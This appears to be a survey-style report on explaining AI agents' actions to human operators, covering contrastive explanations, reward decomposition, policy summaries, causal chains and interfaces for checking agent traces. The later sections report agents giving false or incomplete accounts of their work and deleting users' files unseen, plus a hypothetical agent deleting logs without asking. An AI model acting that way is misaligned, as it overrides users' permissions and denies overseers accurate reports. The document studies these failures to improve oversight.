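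The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, doubt that every explanation has a foil, because people who are merely curious may ask about a fact with no alternative in mind. *Explaining Explanations in AI (2018)* reports the philosopher Ruben's view that traditional theories of explanation can deal with contrasts anyway. The dispute matters little for an operator deciding whether to step in, because the operator usually has some idea of what the agent should have done instead.

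### The goal-plan tree

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) turns these ideas into a procedure for generating explanations. Programmers write down a BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent's goals and the possible ways to achieve them, whereas most AI systems that learn from data have no such written goals or plans.

A goal-plan tree represents these goals and methods. Every branch ends in an action, which may have preconditions and effects. All other nodes are goals. Some goals require the agent to do everything below them, in a fixed order or in any order. Others require it to choose one of several options, each of which may have a condition that must hold before the agent can choose it.

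In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee at a university. It can use a free machine in the kitchen, which requires a staff card. It can also make better coffee with a machine belonging to a colleague, Ann, or buy good but expensive coffee at a shop. The tree looks like this:

- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
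      - Fetch own card, if the agent has one
      - Fetch a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee from the machine
  - Get office coffee, if Ann is in her office (do in order)
    - Go to the office
    - Take a coffee pod
    - Make coffee
  - Get shop coffee, if the agent has money (do in order)
    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Collect the coffee

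Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card and gets coffee from the kitchen. It could have borrowed a colleague's card, and it had money for the shop, but Ann was out. Someone asks, "Why did you fetch your own staff card?"

The procedure starts at this action and works up the tree. The first reason is that the agent had a card of its own, a precondition for fetching it. One step up, the agent had to choose between its own card and a colleague's. Both were available, so the procedure infers that the agent preferred its own.

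The next goal up is to get kitchen coffee. Both this goal and its condition, that a staff card was available, become reasons. At the top of the tree, the agent chose between three sources of coffee. It couldn't get coffee from the office because Ann was absent. It could have gone to the shop, so it must have preferred the kitchen.

The procedure leaves out the goals "get a staff card" and "get coffee", because the options chosen below them are more informative. "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies that the agent wanted coffee. That leaves six reasons:

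| Reason | Kind | Still relevant with the foil "instead of a colleague's card"? |
|---|---|---|
| I had my own card | Belief | Yes |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No |

### Adding a foil

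Now suppose the person asks, "Why did you fetch your own card instead of a colleague's?" The two actions share every goal above them, since borrowing a card would also have been a step towards kitchen coffee. The procedure removes reasons that come from shared goals, because they would apply equally to the foil. However, it keeps reasons that come from the lowest shared goal, "get a staff card", because this is where the agent chose between the two actions. The only reasons left are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

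The procedure also drops the preconditions of any earlier actions. Winikoff assumes that someone who asks about a particular action found everything before it unsurprising. This may not be true of an operator who has just seen a long trace for the first time.

Some foils shorten the answer more than others. If the person asks why the agent fetched its card instead of walking to the shop, the same rules keep all six reasons, because the only goal the two actions share is getting coffee. When the person does not mention a foil, the procedure considers every action the agent could have taken at that point and keeps any reason relevant to at least one of them. In the coffee example, this again gives all six reasons, so a person who wants a short answer has to say what they expected.

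A foil can shorten explanations considerably in larger trees. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the explanations with and without a foil. When the full explanation had more than ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length however long the full one was.

Stating a preference does not explain it, and an operator may want to know why the agent prefers its own card. If programmers had labelled each option with its quality, cost and distance, the earlier version by Winikoff and colleagues could explain that the agent chose worse coffee because it was cheaper and closer.

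Winikoff and colleagues also found evidence that preferences are worth including. In one survey, 109 people ranked five explanations of a coffee choice. Explanations that compared the chosen coffee with specific alternatives, or combined a preference with beliefs, generally ranked higher than those that gave only beliefs or a goal with beliefs. In another survey, about a software assistant, valuings (statements of preference) were more strongly linked to a high ranking than any other element. Respondents did not favour explanations that described how one action prepared for a later one.

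### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Winikoff then tested contrastive explanations on people. Winikoff excluded participants who had failed an attention check or given inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104 of 161 responses. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and a control group saw none.

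In one scenario, the robot mixed the ingredients by hand. The full explanation was that the robot wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and did not have a mixer. The contrastive explanation mentioned only the missing mixer.

| Comparison | Trust in the system | Belief that the system did what it should |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive against full | Higher for both systems | Higher in two of six scenarios |
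| Contrastive against none | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Full against none | No significant difference | Lower in two of six scenarios |

Contrastive explanations had an advantage over full ones, but people trusted the system no more with either kind than with no explanation. In two of the scenarios, people who saw full explanations were even less likely to believe that the system had acted correctly. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations put people off. Participants did not rate the quality of contrastive explanations higher or their level of detail as more suitable, and they felt they understood the system better in only one scenario.

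The advantage in trust is somewhat uncertain. The paper gives conflicting medians for the group with full explanations, so the size of the difference is unclear. The result for the pancake robot was fairly strong (p = 0.009), but the drone result only just reached significance (p = 0.042). In two scenarios, the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanation mentioned a task to guide a first responder. The contrastive explanation left out the guiding task. Participants given the full explanation may have trusted the drone less because one of its reasons looked wrong, not because it gave too many.

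The bigger limitation for an operator is that the experiment measured trust and confidence, not whether people made correct decisions. Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy, so lower confidence in them was a step towards underreliance. But if the drone had made mistakes, the same doubts could have been useful, and higher trust would have been a step towards overreliance.

### When the foil is wrong

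When participants compared the two kinds of explanation directly, they preferred contrastive ones in two scenarios and full ones in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. Winikoff thinks this may be because some contrastive explanations answered a question participants did not have.

In one of the scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation, "because I have a spatula", was meant for people wondering why the robot had not tossed the pancake in the air. Someone who wondered why it was flipping the pancake at all would have wanted to know that the first side was ready, but the contrastive explanation left out this reason because it applied equally to tossing.

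The same problem probably affected the other scenario. A drone with a low battery had accepted a request to guide a first responder, but flew towards a charging station. According to the contrastive explanation, the drone was flying there instead of charging because it had not reached the station yet. Most people would be more likely to wonder why it was not guiding the responder. The reason was its low battery, which only the full explanation mentioned.

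An answer that contrasts the action with the wrong alternative, or foil, can leave out what the person needs without showing that anything is missing. Suppose an agent deletes logs to free some space, and the operator, who expected it to ask before deleting anything, asks why. The agent assumes that the operator would have preferred it to delete the installers, so it replies that the logs took up more space. This is true, but it does not tell the operator that the agent took the instruction to free some space as permission to delete files without asking. The answer omits this reason because it applies equally to the logs and the installers.

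Winikoff's remedy is to let people state the foil themselves. Miller adds that naming a foil also reveals which part of the system's behaviour the person doesn't understand. When nobody names one, Miller suggests comparing the case with what would normally happen. For example, a system that diagnoses an eye disease could explain how the patient differs from typical people without the disease. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* argues that the foil should be the reasoning of the person who has to decide. This is closer to what an operator needs, but the system has to predict that reasoning correctly.

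### Are shorter explanations better?

Winikoff's trust results seem to favour short explanations, and experiments by Tetlock and Boettger, described by Miller, suggest a reason. Participants predicted the grades of a student named David. Some learned only that he studied for 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also received irrelevant facts about him, and their predictions were less extreme. People normally assume that what they are told is relevant, and the effect disappeared when the researchers explained that the facts had been picked at random. Similarly, operators might give less weight to an agent's admission that it did not check whether anyone uses the logs if the explanation also includes five irrelevant reasons.

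Explanations also take attention away from other work. In an experiment reported in *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024), participants connected the cables of a simulated computer network while an AI configured the devices. They judged the AI more trustworthy and more competent when it explained less. The paper also cites a study of teamwork in Minecraft in which a full decision tree overloaded novices.

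But very short explanations can do badly. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people from universities to imagine a kitchen robot that did something unexpected. In one case, the user asks it to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it goes to open the dishwasher first, because it cannot open the door while holding anything. Participants rated the usefulness of six types of explanation on a scale from 1 to 5:

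| Content of the explanation | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|
| The circumstances that decided the action | 4.38 |
| The same circumstances plus a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| Only the high-level goal | 1.59 |
| Only the action | 1.53 |

Unnecessary detail lowered the ratings somewhat, but leaving out the deciding circumstances lowered them far more. The sample was small and academic, and participants rated the explanations without having to use them. Still, a difference of almost three points on a five-point scale is hard to dismiss.

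The low score for goals seems to contradict the finding by Gyevnar and colleagues that purpose is the best predictor of quality. Goals probably scored low because the scenario described the household task, so the participants already knew the robot's goal. The people who rated explanations of the blue car did not know where it was going. An operator who has asked an agent to free disk space learns nothing from "I wanted to free disk space". A goal is worth mentioning if the operator did not set it, for instance because the agent inferred it from a stored preference.

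Gyevnar and colleagues also found that longer explanations received higher ratings, especially if they cited purposes or influences. They suspect that people who made more effort wrote both longer and better explanations, so length may not have been the cause. Miller reports an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues on song recommendations. People formed the most accurate mental models when explanations were correct and complete, although these explanations took more effort to use. Participants liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification.

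People can also like a simple explanation too much. Miller describes experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which participants explained a patient's symptoms. Many chose a single disease over a combination of diseases, even when the combination was more likely. An operator could similarly accept "the logs were old" when the agent acted on a mixture of size, permissions and a misread instruction.

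The evidence therefore supports leaving out anything the operator already knows or that makes no difference to the choice, but not brevity for its own sake. In the coffee example, two reasons were enough because only those two distinguished the agent's own card from a colleague's.

A system can also save the operator's attention by explaining fewer actions. In the study by Wang and colleagues, each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that a person wanted an explanation by 3.3. The researchers designed a procedure based on this result. For every action, the robot keeps a list of the actions the user would expect next. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains the action and adds it to the list. This avoids repeated explanations, but it assumes that an action will no longer surprise the user once the robot has explained it. An agent that used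 this procedure could explain its first deletion and then delete the backups without explaining why.

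## How can an action be explained when the AI has no written goals?

Winikoff's procedure can explain why an agent fetched its own staff card, because programmers wrote the agent's goals and options into a tree. A system trained by reinforcement learning has no such tree. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and learns which actions bring the most reward. Its designers choose what to reward, but the system usually stores what it learns as a large set of numbers in a neural network. None of these numbers is labelled as a goal or preference, so anyone who wants to explain the system's actions has to construct the reasons.

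### Splitting the reward

Many AI systems without written goals choose actions with a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward the system expects if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual, with later rewards counting for less. The system picks the action with the highest value, but the value does not show why that action scored highest. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, gives the example of a car that swerves in a racing game. The car may have swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle, and the value alone does not show which.

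Reward decomposition splits the reward into types that people understand, such as progress and crashes. The system learns a separate value for each type c, and these add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The answer to "why a rather than b?" is then the set of differences:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, b)

Each positive difference is a reason for a and each negative one is a reason for b, so the explanation is contrastive, with b as the foil.

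Suppose a rescue drone turns back while a hiker is still missing, and its operator asks why it didn't continue the search. Its values might look like this:

| Reward type | Return | Continue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Battery risk | −0.5 | −5 | +4.5 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 |

Continuing was better for the rescue, but the battery risk outweighed that benefit by half a point. An operator who knows the battery is new, or who is willing to lose a drone to find the hiker, has reason to overrule the decision.

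These are different objections, and the table does not show which one applies. A battery value of −5 could mean a 5 percent chance of losing a drone worth 100 points, or a 50 percent chance of losing one worth 10. In Malle's terms, the number mixes a belief with a valuing. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the method to show when the system expects each type of reward. The extended method can also forecast events, so a display based on it could show the likelihood of a crash separately from the size of the loss.

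An operator can easily review every difference when there are only two types of reward, but the reward for a system that plays the video game Dota 2 combines more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which contains the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, and just enough disadvantages to show why each of those advantages is necessary. Suppose the drone's values also differed slightly for wind exposure (+0.3) and flight time (−0.2). The disadvantages of returning would then total 4.2. The advantage in battery risk alone would outweigh them, so the explanation would include only battery risk and the rescue.

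Some training methods, such as HRA, produce misleading values because they learn each value as if the system would go on to pursue only that type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues used HRA to train an agent in a small grid world with gold, treasure and cliffs. The agent stood next to the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its separate values showed that it expected to collect gold later, whereas taking the treasure would have ended the game. It never collected the gold. These values were faithful, because they produced the choice, but they were wrong about the future. The researchers proposed a method that instead assumes the system will take its best action overall, and proved that its values converge to the correct ones when the problem is small enough to store every value in a table.

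An operator may also want to change the balance between the rewards. *Strategy Masking* (2025) gives each type of reward a weight that people can adjust after training. Lowering the drone's battery weight from 1 to 0.8 would make continuing worth 2 and returning worth 1.6, so the drone would continue. However, the drone learned those values under its old behaviour, so they may no longer be accurate once its behaviour changes.

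### Reward bars and saliency maps

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such values help people with no training in AI. The 124 participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of the map at each of 14 decision points. They predicted each attack before seeing it. One group saw no explanation. A second saw reward bars, which chart the values for each action by reward type. A third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affected the values, and a fourth saw both.

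At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. The evidence was stronger for the bars (p = 0.012) than for the maps, whose effect was not quite significant (p = 0.086).

The bars also exposed a fault in the agent, which expected penalties for harming friendly units even when it attacked enemies. During training it had made random moves, some of which hit its own side, and its values still reflected those accidents after the random moves had stopped. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen reward bars. Watching the agent would hardly have revealed it, because the agent seemed to attack friendly units only when it had no other option.

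To know when to step in, an operator needs to be able to predict an AI's behaviour in new cases, an ability researchers call simulatability. The results for prediction were less encouraging, as no group got better at it over the session. At three decision points, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with none predicted best. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, against 10 for the other three groups combined. No group did better than guessing when the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, which is the kind of surprising action operators most need help with.

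People can also read too much into a saliency map. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) tested such interpretations by altering the game and checking whether the maps changed as expected. One popular interpretation was that agents in a brick-breaking game learn to aim at tunnels through the wall. When the researchers mirrored the scene, the highlighting around the tunnel did not change to match, so the interpretation does not hold for every tunnel. Similarly, a highlighted battery gauge would show an operator that the reading affected the drone's values, but not that the drone was turning back to save power.

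### Summaries of behaviour

Reward bars explain one decision at a time. An operator deciding whether to let the drone search alone next week needs to know how it generally behaves, but cannot watch hundreds of hours of flight. A policy summary shows a few selected clips instead. (A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation.)

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select situations in which the choice of action matters most. Their importance score is the gap between the system's best and worst options:

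I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

If the drone's best option in a storm is worth 3 and its worst is worth −20, the score is 23 and the storm will probably appear in the summary. When the drone turned back, its two options were worth 1.5 and 1, so the score is only 0.5 and the summary would probably leave out the action the operator asked about. The summary is useful for learning what the drone does when a mistake would be serious, but not for understanding a close decision.

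The program runs many simulations and keeps the five highest-scoring moments, each with the steps just before and after it. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, so that the five clips do not all show the same danger.

In the first experiment, 40 people watched clips of two Pac-Man agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better player. They chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, and far better than with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips were especially misleading when the agents differed most in skill, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on. An operator who watches a new agent for only its first few minutes could make the same mistake. In a second experiment with 48 people, the more varied summaries helped with the hardest comparison.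 People's confidence often did not match their accuracy, and Amir and Amir suspect that viewers do not realise what a short summary leaves out.

The choice of clips also mattered in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, a study by Huber, Weitz and colleagues. They showed 133 people summaries of three Pac-Man agents. One agent had learned only to eat power pills, and another had received an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. The clips showed either important moments or typical ones, with or without saliency maps. People who saw important moments were better at identifying each agent's priorities. Without saliency maps, they were also better at choosing the stronger player. The maps did not significantly improve results, and most participants did not mention using them. One participant did not know whether to prefer an AI that looked around more or one that concentrated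 on a small area.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. Participants had to work out agents' priorities, for example whether a car prioritized speed or staying in the right-hand lane. Reward bars improved their answers in both the driving experiment (127 participants) and the Pac-Man experiment (159 participants), while HIGHLIGHTS clips helped only in Pac-Man. Combining the two was no better overall than using the bars alone, although it seemed to help when an agent's priorities were close.

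The task suited reward bars almost perfectly, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because the bars display priorities directly. But reading the reward function alone would not have given participants the answers. Pac-Man earned 1 point for a normal pill and at least 20 for a ghost, yet an agent trained with these rewards concentrated on normal pills because the maze contained so many. Participants who saw the bars gave more correct answers than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos but felt no more confident or satisfied, so asking operators which explanation they like would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

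HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's own value estimates to pick out important situations, so if the agent is badly trained, the summary may leave out situations that a person would want to see. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that it can also hide differences between agents, because two agents may act alike in the most important situations even if one is much better overall. The paper proposes summarising where their policies disagree instead. This would help an operator whose agent has just been updated see which old expectations no longer hold.

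### Causal chains from action to goal

A graph of causes and effects can explain how an action is supposed to achieve something, which bars and clips cannot. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) used one in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* for an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Their graph links building supply depots to having more depots, then to having more units, and then to destroying the enemy's units and buildings. The researchers drew the links by hand, and the system estimated the strength of each from its experience during training.

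To answer a "why" question, the method follows the chain from the action to the reward. If the chain is long, it keeps only the beginning and end, which give the immediate reason and the eventual goal. For "why not build barracks?", it compares the chain for barracks with the chain for depots and reports the differences. In the paper's example, the agent has one depot and the model calculates that three would be best, so the method answers that the agent needs more depots to destroy more of the enemy.

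The study had 120 participants in four groups. They watched clips of the agent, and three of the groups could ask why it did or did not take an action. All participants then predicted the agent's next move in eight new clips, scoring two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
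| Variables the action is likely to affect | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People who were given the basic causal chains made significantly better predictions than people who were given either no explanation or a list of affected variables. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from watching. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. This is not a drawback if the agent was a mediocre player, as the researchers suggest it may have been.

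The hand-drawn graph is the method's main weakness. A goal tree determines what a BDI agent does, but this graph only models the agent's surroundings, and the agent may have chosen its action for some other reason. Madumal and colleagues tested how well the model predicted the agent's actions in six tasks. The best accuracy was about 95 percent in StarCraft but only 57 percent for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous movements the method could not handle well. An operator should put little faith in explanations from a model that mispredicts the agent's actions so often.

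The methods answer different questions that the drone's operator might ask:

| Method | Operator's question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Why did it turn back instead of continuing? | The battery risk outweighed the better chance of a rescue |
| Saliency map | Which information affected its values? | The battery reading and the wind speed |
| Policy summary | What does it do when a mistake would be costly? | Clips of the drone in storms and near cliffs |
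| Causal chain | How does turning back serve its goal? | It saves the drone, which can then search again tomorrow |

### Explanations while working together

Participants in these studies only watched an agent. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) studied explanations for people working alongside one. In Minecraft, a game in which players build things from blocks, an agent gathered materials while a person built a house. The agent displayed either a short phrase about its current behaviour or a decision tree showing how it chose its actions.

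In a preliminary experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it. Both forms helped them understand the agent's behaviour, but only the tree helped them predict what it would do next. When 30 other people had to build the house, the tree's advantage disappeared. Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with the tree or no explanation, while experts were slower with explanations. Participants still rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent than the one without explanations. The researchers had designed the agent's policy by hand, so the study did not show whether the results carry over to learned policies.

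*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested a learned policy in Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent make soup together. The agent's upper layer selects one of twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in the pot, and its lower layer carries out the movements. The designers wrote the list of subtasks, so the system can report its choice in words people understand. The 38 participants received these reports as text, as speech or not at all.

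Neither form significantly improved performance, although the sample was small and many participants were experienced gamers. Spoken reports weakened people's sense of a bond with the agent. Fernandes and Sardinha think speech made people expect a partner, which the agent could not be. It had no plan and chose a new subtask at every step, so "I'm getting an onion" described only its current choice, which it could change at the next step. Such a report also describes what the agent is doing without explaining why, and an operator could easily mistake it for a plan.

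*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends these methods to teams of agents. In its study with 20 participants, a summary of how several agents coordinated their tasks helped people answer questions about the agents more than separate graphs of each agent's behaviour did. In the study designed for *ReShap* (2026), people see a simplified version of a policy that plays Atari games and work out which action the simplified version would take. A correct answer helps an operator only if the original policy would take the same action.

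### Agents that write their own reasons

Language models can help construct explanations. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model receives the code of the reward function used to train a controller and splits the function into components with short names. This saves designers some work, but a badly chosen name could mislead the operator about what the system is rewarded for.

An agent built on a language model, like the one clearing the server's disk, can explain itself without reward bars or a causal graph. If the operator asks why it deleted the logs, it can state a goal, a belief and a preference, and answer follow-up questions about any alternative the operator names. But unlike reward bars, which show the values that selected the action, a language model's explanation can be convincing even when the reason it gives played no part in the choice.

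## How should an agent's work be presented for checking?

An operator who doubts an agent's stated reasons can look at the trace of what it did. But the trace is often too long to read, and a summary may leave out the step that went wrong. Researchers have recently begun to test other formats with people who have to check an agent's work.

### What agents show

Computer-use agents carry out tasks by clicking and typing in ordinary programs and websites. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven of these agents to work out what their designers have to decide. An agent can display its actions and where on the screen they happen, its reasoning, its next step, its overall plan, and whether it is running, finished or waiting for the user. Designers also decide whether this information stays available afterwards, which matters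 to an operator who was doing something else while the agent worked.

Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft, shows nearly all of this. The user first sees a plan and can edit it. While the agent works, one panel describes each action in text and summarises each group of actions, and another shows the live browser and stores screenshots. Clicking an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. At the end, the agent gives its answer and summarises how it reached it.

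Other agents show less of their work, and the damage can happen out of sight. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents. In one, a user who had asked Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop could not see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. Limited visibility of this kind was found in 38 incidents. In 152, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. These counts cover only reported incidents, so they do not measure how often such failures happen. But most of the 152 involved output that people could read in full, such as a report by the consultancy Deloitte with invented academic references, so making work visible does not guarantee that anyone will notice its errors.

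### Long traces and short reports

Most of an agent's trace is useless for checking its work. For *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers reviewed 96 traces of agents doing tasks on the web. The average trace had about twelve steps, only three of which contained anything a person would need to verify the answer. In the others, the agent was loading pages, scrolling, retrying failed actions or following searches it later abandoned. These were short tasks, and an agent that works for hours leaves a far longer trace.

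Watching a recording is slow too. In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) asked six people to find out why an agent had failed at three web tasks. The participants had both a screen recording and the agent's workflow, but still needed about 15 minutes to find the faults. They also knew that something had gone wrong, which made their job easier than that of an operator who doesn't know whether there is a fault. Most of the faults were small, such as a filter the agent had not applied or a search button it had not clicked. Some causes remained unclear. When a click on a search box did nothing, one participant could not tell whether the agent or the website was to blame.

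An agent's final report is much quicker to read than its action log, but it covers little of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with action logs in thousands of developers' sessions with coding agents and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary doesn't need to list every file the agent opened, but the reports were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. If the disk-space agent planned to delete installers and then deleted logs, its report might still describe the installer cleanup that the operator had approved.

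An agent's report of its work can also be false. In the experiments in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Depending on the model, between 59 and 96 percent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program had produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 679 user complaints about agents that misrepresented their actions. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had.

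*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can complete a task successfully and still misdescribe in its report what it observed or what a file contains. An operator who relies on that description for the next task carries the mistake into that task.

### Small errors in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The researchers first watched participants use an unmodified version of Magentic-UI to run three tasks at once: adding a Hawaiian pizza to a shopping cart, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website, and working out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

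Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium in ten of twelve. In the failed pizza order, the participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant read this and believed it, but the cart held only two. Because the log itself was wrong, the participant could have caught the error only by looking at the cart.

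The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Half of the participants in those attempts noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents have separate prices. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent had asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Several participants opened the trace only when the answer looked odd. People who check this way will miss an estimated price, because the total looks as reasonable as any other. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

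Participants also disagreed about what counted as a correct answer. Aquarium prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Another participant saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Checking an agent's work therefore includes deciding what to accept, and a display has to show the choices the agent made on the person's behalf.

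### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

For the next study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited text justified the answer in a short paragraph, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside those that were met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Participants imagined they were returning to a finished task and judged whether the output was correct. They could always open the full trace.

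| Summary | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39 percent | 92 percent | 391 seconds |
| Cited text | 52 percent | 83 percent | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65 percent | 100 percent | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong outputs correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so a few different answers would have changed the comparison. Each kind of summary was also tested on its own three tasks, and the errors in the flowchart tasks may have been harder to find. The study cannot separate this from the effect of the flowchart. Eight of the 12 participants had taken part in the earlier study, so they already knew the agent. The results are a reason to investigate checklists further, but they don't establish that checklists work better.

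Participants' comments partly support the ranking. When they accepted a wrong output, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One said that the steps looked logical, and another said that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

### Why a reasonable process reassures people

The same steps can produce a right or a wrong answer. "Open the aquarium's website, find the prices, multiply by four visits, compare with the annual pass" describes both a correct calculation and one that uses an invented price for the child. The flowchart shows the steps the two calculations share but omits the detail that differs. A person who checks whether the steps make sense is checking the plan, but most of the errors in these studies were in how the agent carried it out.

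Supporting evidence can reassure people in a similar way. One participant approved a wrong result because the display had evidence for every criterion they could think of. Another objected that citations make the reader follow the agent's path, even though other websites might have a different answer. For example, a screenshot of a price shows that the agent found that price, but not whether it looked in the best place.

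Seeing the process can still help a checker. Some participants found errors by noticing that a step was missing, for example when the agent was supposed to find reviews written by parents but never checked whether a reviewer had children. The specification gave so little context that people went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited text. One participant found the specification's context "very torn apart". Participants ranked the full trace as the display that would help them most in verifying an answer, although they liked it least overall.

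A list of requirements gives the checker conditions that could turn out to be false, whereas a flowchart shows steps that have already happened. Listed assumptions show where the agent could have chosen differently, including alternatives ("foils" in contrastive explanation) that the operator had not thought of. The aquarium participants could have corrected "assumed that the family lives outside Washington" in seconds if they had seen it listed, but hardly anyone noticed the choice in the trace.

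Information that the agent looked for and did not find is especially easy to overlook, because a record of actions has no obvious place to list it. One participant preferred the specification for this reason and felt that the other summaries conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". The operator also needs to know whether the agent found nothing or found something that contradicts a requirement. If the disk-space agent found no retention rule for the logs, the operator should ask someone, but if it found a rule that the company must keep them for seven years, the operator should stop the deletion.

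A flowchart for that agent would show it measuring the folders, selecting the largest, deleting it and confirming the free space, all of which sounds sensible. A specification might read:

- Requirement: 60 gigabytes are free. Met.
- Requirement: nobody needs the deleted files. Unknown.
- Assumption: old logs have no further use.
- Not found: any rule on how long to keep them.

The operator can see at once which line to investigate. However, the list is only as accurate as the information used to make it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ticked a requirement whenever the trace recorded it as done, even if it was not, so they would have ticked the item missing from the pizza order.

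### Combining the checklist with the trace

The third study tested an interface that combined the most promising features. It placed the requirements and assumptions beside the full trace and linked them, so that selecting a requirement scrolled to the text and screenshot that supported it. A green tick marked requirements the agent had met, a yellow question mark those it had left unknown, and a red cross those it had contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four outputs with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the outputs were wrong. This time the researchers rotated the tasks between the two displays.

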